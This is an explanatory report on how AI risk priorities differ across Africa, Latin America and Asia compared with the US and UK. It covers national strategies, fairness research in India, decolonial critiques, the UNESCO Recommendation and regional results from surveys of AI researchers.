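# How AI risk priorities differ across research communities outside the US and UK

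## Whose priorities are compared, and how a ranking of harms is made

No government, university or company has the staff and money to work on every harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. A risk priority is how high a group ranks one harm relative to others when attention, money or rules are limited. Since the late 2010s, researchers and policymakers in Africa, Latin America, South Asia and East Asia have said which harms they would deal with first. Their rankings often differ from those set in Washington, London and the leading AI companies. Since 2023, governments have set up summits, testing institutes and scientific panels on AI risks, where these disagreements can be raised.

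The AI policy researcher Chinasa Okolo (2025) argued in *A new writing series*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution in Washington, that the dominant discussion of AI safety often puts abstract future scenarios ahead of harms that marginalised people already suffer. This common account of the difference may be right, but it is hard to check. Researchers have to decide whose opinions represent a region and how to turn those opinions into a ranking of harms.

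### Researchers, governments and publics

A research community consists of the people in a country or region who study AI or its effects professionally. They answer to funders, journals and colleagues abroad. A government wants to attract investors and has to consider elections or rivals, so its AI strategy is partly promotional. The general public mostly encounters AI through phones, employers and the news. These groups can disagree even within one city, where a ministry may publish an optimistic plan for AI while academics campaign against the city's face-recognition cameras, so a survey of one group is poor evidence of another's priorities.

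The term "Global South" hides even more variation. It covers the lower-income and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia, though some authors, including Okolo, prefer "Global Majority". Its boundaries are unclear. UN Trade and Development includes China, which builds some of the world's most capable AI, but excludes Japan and South Korea, whose researchers also work outside the US and UK.

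In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) sort Global South countries by what they can do and what they want. Most African Union members put development first. The Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN balances between rules set elsewhere. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia try to shape rules of their own, while Pacific and Caribbean island states work mainly through regional and multilateral bodies. These groups are still coarse. India and Brazil are in the same one, but according to 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, Brazil wants rights-based regulation and clearer duties for large technology companies, whereas India treats the same companies as essential infrastructure. The scheme also covers only states, so it doesn't show what Indian or Brazilian researchers think.

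### The harms and the institutions

Several harms come up repeatedly. Bias means a system treats some people worse than others, often because its training data held few people like them. Surveillance is the use of AI to watch people on a scale human watchers could not manage. Disinformation is deliberate falsehood, which now includes cheap fake audio and video. Job loss includes the worsening of the jobs that remain. Concentrated power means whoever owns the strongest systems gains wealth and political weight at everyone else's expense. The US and China host roughly 86% of the world's data centre capacity, according to *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs. Weapons range from malicious software to biological agents and arms that choose their own targets.

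Loss of control is the least familiar of the seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The most extreme scenarios are existential risks, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. The concern is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

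People also group these harms differently, so comparing studies by their headings alone can suggest disagreements that don't exist. Bengio and colleagues divide harms into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The African Union's 2024 strategy, as described in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), has four groups: environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias and poor data protection, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) also has a "structural" category, but uses it for slower harms such as concentrated power. It puts labour-market disruption among "proximate" harms, which come from systems already in use.

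Four kinds of institution matter most for what follows:

- The AI summits bring governments, companies and researchers together. The series began in the UK in 2023, moved to Seoul and Paris, and reached New Delhi in February 2026, as South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) and Okolo between them record.
- AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The UK's own, the AI Security Institute (2026), lists ten members of their international network. Kenya is the only African one, and Latin America and South Asia have none.
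- The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the science on general-purpose AI, under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a 40-member body of the United Nations, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 to assess the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts every year.

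### Four ways to get a ranking

Researchers can identify a group's priorities by offering a list to choose from, asking an open question, collecting probability estimates, or coding the contents of official documents. The choice of method can change the ranking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used two of these methods on the same panel of 272 specialists and produced two different rankings.

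Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answered in several rounds, saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds, and could revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They also picked the three risks, out of all 24, that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth by picks and twentieth by severity. Part of the gap may exist because everyone could pick any risk, but only people with relevant knowledge rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale didn't capture.

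Asking people to pick from a list of harms is quick and forces them to leave some out. It works well for comparing countries, provided everyone sees the same list, but it doesn't show how much more a person worries about one harm than another, or why. The ranking also depends on how the harms are grouped into entries. In this study, "weapons and cyberattacks" came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" was a single entry, with 22.1%, so people afraid of police cameras and people afraid of fake election videos chose the same option. "Loss of consensus reality", which is closely related to disinformation, was a separate entry, with 21.6%. If these two had been combined, their share would have been between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many experts chose both, and the combined entry could easily have come first.

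An open question, such as "what worries you most about AI?", lets respondents name harms that a fixed list leaves out. The African Union strategy, for example, counts unequal access to AI as a risk, but none of the 24 entries is devoted to it, though one on power and unfairly shared benefits comes close. A respondent in Lagos or Dhaka could write it in answer to an open question. However, respondents tend to mention whatever was in the news that week, and the researcher must still sort thousands of free-form answers into categories. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because someone who doesn't mention biological weapons may think them unlikely or may not have thought of them.

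Probability estimates come closest to separating what people believe from what they care about, because two groups can compare their numbers and see whether they disagree about the facts. But the estimates are still beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues stress. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

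The study's severity scale is reasonable for measuring harm to the world, but it is a bad way to find out what a small country should fear. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, and the collapse of one nation's infrastructure counted only as "severe", one level down. Barbados has a yearly output of well under $10 billion, so it could lose all of that without reaching the top of the financial scale.

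A panel also cannot represent regions that have very few members on it. Of the experts whose region Saeri and colleagues report, 79% came from North America or Europe, while three experts came from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa. The study is good evidence of how a mostly Western group of specialists ranks harms, but it provides almost no evidence of how African specialists rank them.

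Governments rarely answer questionnaires, so researchers study their documents instead. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national strategies. They coded each strategy for tone, emphasis on development, prominence of safety, and level of institutional detail. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) covers 327 documents from the African Union, ASEAN, the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC and the G20 group of large economies. A language model did the first round of coding, and the researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand.

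Coding of this kind measures what governments choose to say in public. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that it does not measure what governments carry out. Their ratings also varied with the type of statement, with attention to safety medium to high in Ethiopia's strategy but low in its leaders' speeches. Turobov and colleagues found the same ten core themes in all four forums, including gender equality, climate, work and digital transformation. These themes are topics rather than ranked harms, so the overlap does not show that the forums share priorities. APEC and the G20 also both include the United States, so whatever all four forums share is not distinctively non-Western.

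News coverage is another indirect measure of priorities. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared outlets in six countries, including India and South Africa, and found that the prominence of different AI risks varied by country. This ranking is made by editors, and it probably influences how the public would answer an open-ended question.

### Why groups that agree on the odds can rank differently

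Risk managers commonly rank harms by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by the size of the loss it would cause. For example, suppose a hypothetical harm A has a 90% chance of causing a loss of 1 unit, and a hypothetical harm B has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100 units. A is much more likely, but its expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while B's is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so a group that ranks by expected loss puts B first.

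In a country three times as exposed to A, perhaps because its courts are weak or its people have no other source of news, the same event does 3 units of harm, so A's expected harm rises to 2.7. B's is still 2, so A now ranks first, even though the probability estimates are the same. The order flips once exposure to A passes about 2.2 times the original level, which is not a huge difference between two countries.

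Differences in exposure are thus one reason priorities differ, even when no one is mistaken. Bengio and colleagues accept the general point that risks may show up differently across countries because adoption, infrastructure and institutions vary.

Rankings can also differ because groups disagree about likelihood. If a group in the first country thinks B has a 0.5% chance instead of 2%, B's expected harm drops to 0.5 and A ranks higher. This matters most for small probabilities, because hardly any evidence can distinguish 0.5% from 2% for an event that has never happened. For this kind of disagreement, at least, better evidence could in principle bring the two sides together.

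Priorities also depend on what a country has the power to change. Suppose a government's whole AI budget could halve A but would take only a hundredth off B, because the companies that could prevent B are abroad. Spending on A saves 0.45 units and spending on B saves 0.02, so a sensible minister works on A, even while believing that B is the greater danger. Capacity, meaning the computing power, staff, data and institutions a country needs to build, test or regulate AI, is very unequal. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to incidents such as cybersecurity breaches, while low-income countries have six. A country without defences may put B low because it can do nothing about it alone, or high in international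 talks because it needs others to act.

The last source is values. Expected loss treats a hundred losses of 1 unit as being as bad as one loss of 100, and many people don't accept that. Someone who thinks an irreversible disaster is worse than the total of its individual losses may put B first even in the country exposed to A, while someone who thinks people suffering now have the stronger claim may put A first everywhere. The severity scale in the Delphi study had to cover both deaths and voter suppression, and data can't determine how to weigh one against the other.

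Readers can rarely tell from a ranking alone whether it reflects judgments about probability, exposure, power to act, or values. A researcher in Nairobi who ranks disinformation above loss of control may doubt that loss of control will happen, expect disinformation to hit Kenya harder, see more that Kenyans can do about it, or think it matters more. Critics on both sides tend to assume the explanation that suits them. To isolate judgments about probability, researchers have to ask about probability directly, and they need separate questions to distinguish the other three.

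### Four tests of inclusion

A region's priorities do not always reach international institutions. Four signs can help show whether they have: people who held the view were represented, the institution's text changed, its work programme changed, or the priorities received funding.

Panel seats are the easiest measure of representation to count, but also the one most easily given too much weight. The advisory panel of the 2026 International AI Safety Report includes nominees from Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The same edition dropped bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues meant it to complement broader assessments such as the UN panel's. The narrowing followed a consultation, and some of those nominees may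 well have favoured it, but no one could have predicted it by counting seats.

A changed text is better evidence, as long as the new wording can be traced to the people who asked for it and not to another delegation that wanted the same thing. But nothing beyond the text may change. Okolo complained in early 2025 that pledges to help Global Majority countries build AI had been hard to turn into measurable progress. Changing the work programme is more demanding, because an institute that starts testing models in Swahili or Hindi has to move staff off other work.

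Cai and Guan propose an even stricter test of inclusion. They argue that getting developing countries to sign agreements is not difficult, and that inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models, regulate what they buy, build datasets and use computing power. This test mostly measures funding, and it identifies empty promises well. It is less good at detecting influence, because a donor can pay for a data centre that nobody in the receiving country considered the top priority.

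## First accounts of AI's harms in Asia, Africa and Latin America, 2016 to 2022

### What Asian governments listed first

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national AI plan on 20 July 2017 that aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's English text, *Full Translation* (2017), lists the harms as changes to employment, effects on law and social theory, violations of privacy, and trouble in international relations. A later passage directs officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

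The same plan presents surveillance as a benefit. The State Council expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help keep society stable. Governments seldom describe themselves as a source of danger, so their strategies are a poor guide to harms the state might cause.

Two years later, Chinese researchers produced a different kind of list, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the principles on 25 May 2019. The 15 principles include caution about uses of AI that could have huge effects on employment, and cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The last encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and of superintelligence, which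 would surpass them. Researchers in Beijing had therefore expressed concern about such systems in writing before Chinese scholars were surveyed about strong AI in 2021.

It is unclear how much that principle mattered in China. Zeng was partly addressing foreigners. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) quotes him saying that the drafters wanted a dialogue with international society. Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* reports that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also endorsed the principles, but endorsing a call for more research doesn't oblige a company to do anything. That August, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference issued legal guidelines, apparently only in Chinese. CSET's *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)* (2019) highlights software bugs, hackers, algorithmic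 bias and structural unemployment among the dangers they describe.

India's government worried most about getting too little AI. Its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, published the discussion paper *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2018, according to an SFLC.in piece of the same title. The paper picks five sectors for investment, including healthcare and agriculture, and names five barriers. Four are shortages of expertise, usable data, affordable resources and collaboration. Only the fifth, weak privacy and security, concerns harm that AI might do to people.

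The ethics chapter, which starts on page 85, covers bias, unexplained decisions, privacy and liability. Its privacy proposals are fairly detailed, ranging from a data protection law to school lessons on consent. NITI Aayog suggested finding and reducing bias one use at a time, and pointed out that human officials are biased too. It also proposed that people should not be able to sue over speculative damage or fear of future damage. This would protect developers from frivolous claims, but also stop courts from hearing cases about harm that had not happened yet.

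NITI Aayog thanked IBM, Intel, nVIDIA and McKinsey for their help, and Accenture for a "special contribution". Foreign companies that sell AI services therefore helped set India's national AI priorities. *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, by Abraham, Hickok and other Indian researchers, still called the result a welcome step.

Japan was short of workers, and its Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which the government adopted in 2019, presents AI as a way to cope with an ageing population and empty rural areas. None of its seven principles is about job loss. The document raises concerns that people would depend on AI too much, or that someone would use it to control behaviour. It also calls for protection against unfair data collection and infringements of sovereignty if one country came to dominate AI. Dependence on foreign technology was thus already an official worry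 in a rich country with large technology companies of its own. The council behind the principles included people from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Sony, who had commercial reasons to share that worry.

### Why US fairness methods fit India badly

The most detailed early evidence from South Asia came from *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with 10 to 30 years of work on social justice or with marginalised communities. They wanted to know whether the usual methods for finding and correcting bias, most of which come from the US, would work in India. Few researchers had studied this. Of 138 papers at the leading conference on algorithmic fairness in 2019 and 2020, only one dealt substantially with a non-Western setting, the predictive policing system in New Delhi.

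The first difficulty is the data. Fairness tests assume that each record corresponds to one person, but Indian women often borrow phones, many people use several SIM cards, and the men of a household may answer surveys on behalf of the women. About half the population had no internet access and left few records at all. Collecting more data may not help if the same people keep supplying it. Some of those interviewed described women's safety apps whose users were mostly middle class and tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as dangerous, which could then draw more police there. (Dalits are the people whom the caste system places at the bottom.)

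US researchers usually check for bias by race and gender, but an Indian system can discriminate by caste, which it may infer from a surname, an occupation or spending on beef. Postcodes are a common proxy for race in segregated American cities, but they work less well as a proxy where slums and expensive houses share a street. Retraining a Western model on local data can also go wrong. A company that supplied face recognition to police in eight Indian states used photographs of film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned.

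Even with perfect data, people would disagree about what fairness requires, and engineering can't settle the disagreement. Under equal opportunity, a popular US measure, qualified people in every group must be approved at the same rate. India's constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for groups that have suffered long discrimination, and nearly everyone interviewed raised them as a model for fair algorithms. The two standards can conflict. Suppose a lender has 400 creditworthy applicants from dominant castes and 50 who are Dalit, and lends to 20% of each group and to nobody else. It makes 80 loans to the first group and 10 to the second, so it passes the equal-opportunity test, and Dalits receive 11% of the loans. If 30% of the loans were reserved for Dalits, they would receive 27 of the 90. The lender would then approve 54% of the creditworthy Dalits and about 16% of the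 others, and would fail the test.

Some of the complaints were about the same openness to experiments that the government had promoted. NITI Aayog had offered India as an "ideal test-bed" for solutions that other developing countries could use. Several of the people whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed said that AI developers, Indian and foreign, treated Indians as "petri dishes" and gave them almost no way to complain.

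The study explains well how harms happen but gives little evidence of how common they are. Its participants were experts speaking for others, the interviewers chose them partly through personal contacts, and a third lived outside India. Nobody asked them to compare caste bias with cyberattacks or loss of control, so the interviews don't show how participants would rank these risks. The researchers worked at Google, though three of the five were Indian.

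### Missing languages and foreign companies in Africa

African researchers began by trying to get more Africans into the field. The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual machine-learning meeting, was first held in South Africa in 2017. Masakhane, a volunteer network that started soon afterwards, builds translation and other tools for African languages. Both treated exclusion as the first problem to solve. The evidence was mostly a lack of datasets, tools and published research, which is easy to demonstrate but hard to classify as a harm that AI does to people.

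In 2020 Arthur Gwagwa and colleagues reviewed how governments and companies were using AI in Africa, and asked policymakers to concentrate on gender equity, cultural and linguistic diversity, and changes in the labour market. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued more broadly that year that Western technology companies were gaining power resembling colonial rule over African societies through data and digital infrastructure, often in the name of helping people. She called this the algorithmic colonisation of Africa. Gwagwa's group could accept most of her argument and still disagree about the remedy, since better policy for imported systems assumes that African countries will keep importing them.

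Governments mostly described what they lacked. In 2021, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published a survey of African governments. The needs it reported included training, stronger institutions, and help with laws and policies. These answers are useful to donors, but they are little evidence of which risks the governments prioritized, because the survey asked officials about needs.

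### Welfare and policing in Latin America

Mexico and Uruguay were among the first Latin American countries with AI strategies. Sambasivan and colleagues write that these strategies, like India's and Tunisia's, endorse fairness and transparency but pay less attention to what is fair locally. Mexico's 2018 strategy was also short-lived, because the government that commissioned it left office that December.

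Researchers in the region focused on systems the state was already using on poor people. In 2018, officials in the Argentine province of Salta promoted a program, developed with Microsoft, that they said could predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires examined the published method and found that the test data included near-copies of the training data. A model can do well on such a test by memorizing cases, so the reported accuracy was too high. This was unusually good evidence because anyone with the same files could check it. The critics' larger objection, which would have applied even to an accurate model, was that the program gave the state a list of girls to watch and did nothing about the causes of teenage pregnancy.

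The early evidence on policing was thinner. A Brazilian network of security researchers counted arrests that police made with face recognition in 2019 and reported that about nine in ten of the people whose race was known were Black, far above the Black share of Brazil's population. But Brazilian police also arrest Black people disproportionately without the software, so measuring how much face recognition added to the disparity would require a comparison with ordinary arrests in the same places.

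### The decolonial argument, step by step

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac tried to explain why such cases kept occurring in similar kinds of places. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Png at Oxford. Mohamed is South African and had helped found the Indaba, so the paper comes partly from African research and partly from the industry it criticises.

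Mohamed and colleagues begin by arguing that scientists' values affect which projects they choose and how people use the results. Medical researchers learned this from abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study in the US, and adopted rules about consent and the fair distribution of risk. AI researchers were slower to learn it. The Asilomar principles of 2017, an early and influential set, concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence. Mohamed and colleagues argue that those who wrote the principles neglected whose values count, and that people in conflict zones in developing countries face such risks first.

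The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used "coloniality" for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule in the economy, in government, and in ideas about gender and what counts as knowledge. Mohamed and colleagues argue that AI inherits these patterns. They give five kinds of example: automated decisions by the state, low-paid data labelling, the testing of unfinished systems on people with little protection, the writing of international rules, and development projects. They conclude that nobody can properly understand AI's harms without this history. They recommend that engineers examine the assumptions in their own work, that powerful institutions learn from marginalized people, and that communities share control of the systems that affect them.

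Several of these claims are empirical, and some hold up better than others. In one of the main examples, Mohamed and colleagues write that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there, and intended to use them later in the US and UK. The dates fit for Nigeria. But Kenyans voted in August 2017, after both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election, so the tools can't have been tested in that election for use in either. The weaker claim, that companies do things in poorly regulated countries that they couldn't do at home, doesn't depend on this case.

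The claim about data labelling is harder to test. Mohamed and colleagues observe that many of the workers live in former colonies. But so do most of the world's poor, and a company looking for the cheapest labour would end up in many of the same places whatever their history. Separating the two explanations would require comparing countries with similar wages but different colonial histories. Colonial history may explain the wages, but it isn't obvious that adding this earlier cause changes the prediction about where companies will go.

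Other claims are about justice, and no data could refute them. Mohamed and colleagues and NITI Aayog could agree on what labellers are paid and still disagree about whether the exchange is fair. Mohamed and colleagues accept that labelling brings income and flexible work, but they still regard it as extraction when the pay is very low and the workers have little protection. NITI Aayog recommended tax holidays to attract the same work, because it could employ people who lose their jobs to automation.

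Two opposing criticisms of decolonial theory apply to its use in AI, though neither was written about AI. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in 2012 that decolonisation means giving back land, and that using the word for improvements to schools or research makes it harmless. The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argued in 2022 that the word now covers almost everything, and that tracing African affairs back to colonialism ignores what Africans have chosen for themselves. Mohamed and colleagues anticipate the first criticism by distinguishing territorial from structural decolonisation, and they warn against reducing the world to oppressors and oppressed. Táíwò's criticism is more damaging, and one of Mohamed and colleagues' own examples supports it. They treat the 2019 G20 summit as a sign that developing countries' interests go unheard, but India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign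 its declaration on data flows, which suggests that their governments had some power.

Mohamed and colleagues call autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence critical issues, and ask that technical safety research also address social harms. Their paper is sometimes wrongly grouped with dismissals of long-term AI safety.

### Where published principles came from

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, most of them less than three years old. Organisations in the US and UK had issued 34 of them, or 40%. The European Union and its member states had issued 19, Japan four, and India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates one each. African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies.

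The search method explains some of that gap. Jobin and colleagues used English search terms, accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and stopped looking on 23 April 2019, a month before the Beijing principles came out. Nothing from mainland China is on the list, and neither are Japan's human-centred principles. A Spanish or Portuguese text could be included only in translation, so the lack of South American documents is weak evidence that none existed. The lack of African documents is stronger evidence, since many African governments publish in English or French.

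Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 documents and fairness in 68. Solidarity, which the guidelines mostly connected with AI's effects on work, appears in six. Employment was the near-term priority in the plan of China, one of the two leading AI powers, but it was a minor theme in what was treated as a global consensus. Jobin and colleagues also found that organisations often used the same word to mean different things, as the clash between equal opportunity and reservations would suggest.

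### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO gave the missing regions a formal part in drafting its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. In 2020 it appointed 24 experts from around the world to write a first draft. They chose Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, as their chair. Yi Zeng, who had led the work on the Beijing principles, was also in the group. After public consultations and negotiations between governments, all 193 member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time, having left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

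This clearly meets the first test of inclusion, that the people who hold a view have a seat. The second, that they changed the text, is harder to establish because the final wording doesn't record who proposed what. The most likely candidates are the passages on low- and middle-income countries, including landlocked and small island states, which call on richer members to share knowledge and help build capacity. Another is the value of living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It resembles ubuntu, a southern African idea that people become persons through one another, though other traditions have similar ideas. The Recommendation also opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, which rates citizens on their general behaviour. Researchers in Asia and Latin America had raised fears that this clause addresses, but the European Commission proposed its own ban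 on social scoring in April 2021, so no one region can be credited with the clause.

Because of the Recommendation, UNESCO staff began helping governments assess how ready they were to apply it, but they could not make any government do so. Governments decide how to carry out a UNESCO recommendation, which is not a treaty, and report on their progress every few years. There is no penalty for ignoring it. The Recommendation also places no legal duties on companies, and the United States, home to the most important AI companies, had not signed up to it. China had signed up, but the clause against mass surveillance did not give people there a right to have surveillance cameras removed.

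## What surveys of AI researchers show about regions, 2019 to 2025

Surveys can measure how many researchers share the objections raised in interviews and declarations, if they reach enough people in each region. Between 2019 and 2025, several teams surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, mostly to learn what the field as a whole thought. Two of the teams also published some results by region, which conflict with the common claim that only Westerners worry about extinction. But these results are weak evidence, and they include almost no information about Africa or Latin America.

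### Results by region of first degree

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 answered. Each respondent saw five issues, drawn at random from a list of 13, and rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to "carefully manage" them over the next ten years. The scale ran from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

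Most issues had an average rating of about 2.5. The top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy, and mass surveillance. Only competition between the US and China over AI rated much lower, at about 1.8. Its average rating was 2.26 among people with first degrees from China, 1.90 among those with first degrees from the US, and 1.59 among those with first degrees from Europe.

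The gap between the Chinese and American groups was not statistically significant. Each person rated only five of the 13 issues, so at most about 200 people rated this one, and each national group was a fraction of that. Most of the Chinese group had probably left China, since so few respondents did their research there that Zhang and colleagues excluded them from a comparison of trust in national militaries. The score of 2.26 is therefore better evidence about Chinese researchers abroad than about those in China.

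The wording also makes low scores hard to interpret. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, someone who considers the rivalry dangerous might still give it a low score because they doubt that companies and governments can do anything about it. This could have affected some groups more than others. People with first degrees from China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than people with first degrees from the US did, so they may have been more willing to rate management by companies as important.

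In an earlier survey, the American public rated the same issue 2.52. That is 0.62 points from the rating by researchers with American degrees, while researchers with American degrees and those with Chinese degrees were 0.36 points apart. On this issue, being a researcher seems to have mattered more than where one studied.

The second set of regional results comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, 15% of those the researchers could reach. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 10% among those with a first degree from Asia and 5% among those with one from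 North America or Europe.

If that were the only question, it would suggest that Asian researchers were the most worried. But Grace and colleagues also asked everyone to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The medians were as follows (they don't add up to 100%, because each is the middle answer for that outcome alone):

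| Outcome | First degree in Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

On this question, the Asian group was more optimistic than the others and gave no more weight to the worst outcome than they did. The regional gap in fear of extinction appears with one question wording but not another.

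Rounding may explain some of this. People asked for a small probability often answer 5% or 10%, and few answer 7%. If 51 people out of 100 say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. Something similar happened within the survey, where different random groups saw different versions of the extinction question. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment through human "inability to control" advanced AI. This can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI of any kind, yet its median was 10% instead of 5%, a difference as large as the one between continents. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of people gave a probability of at least 10%.

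The Asian group did expect such machines about 11 years earlier than everyone else. That could explain why some of its members gave more weight to dramatic outcomes, good or bad. But the group includes people who studied in China, India, Iran and Japan, and the survey doesn't show whether they agreed with one another.

These regional results are also forecasts, not priorities. Grace and colleagues asked separately how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, which is closer to a ranking of harms. Of all respondents, 86% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The next highest shares were for manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). Grace and colleagues' published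 regional comparisons don't cover these scenarios.

### Main worries and probabilities of disaster

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a University College London team ran between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team surveyed researchers with AI papers on a large preprint server and kept 4,260 responses. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

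Respondents named malicious use most often (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's attention to long-term, speculative dangers.

The 3% in London is the share of people who named existential risk, while the 5% in Berkeley is a median estimate of the probability that AI will end humanity, so both can be right. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fake videos during the next election. If every researcher thought that way, the London team would have found that 0% named existential risk, and Grace and colleagues would still have found a median of 5%. The two surveys also agree on a good deal. False information topped one list of concerns and came third on the other.

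The London figure also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted several related worries separately: "alignment and control", meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these would come to as much as 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is more than malicious use alone received, but consistency would require merging malicious use with misuse too, for a total of up to 20.5%. Losing control of AI was therefore the main worry of more than 3% of respondents, but still of a minority.

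Respondents' worries also varied with their expectations about the technology. About half thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not inevitable. If researchers in one region expect artificial general intelligence sooner than researchers elsewhere, their worries may differ even if their values are the same.

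### The dispute over asking for probabilities

Several researchers objected to the Berkeley survey as soon as it came out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that some questions told respondents to assume machines would outperform humans at everything, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He said the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this drew attention away from more urgent problems.

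Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity's survival. O'Donovan and colleagues object to forecasting questions in general, because such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and so hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

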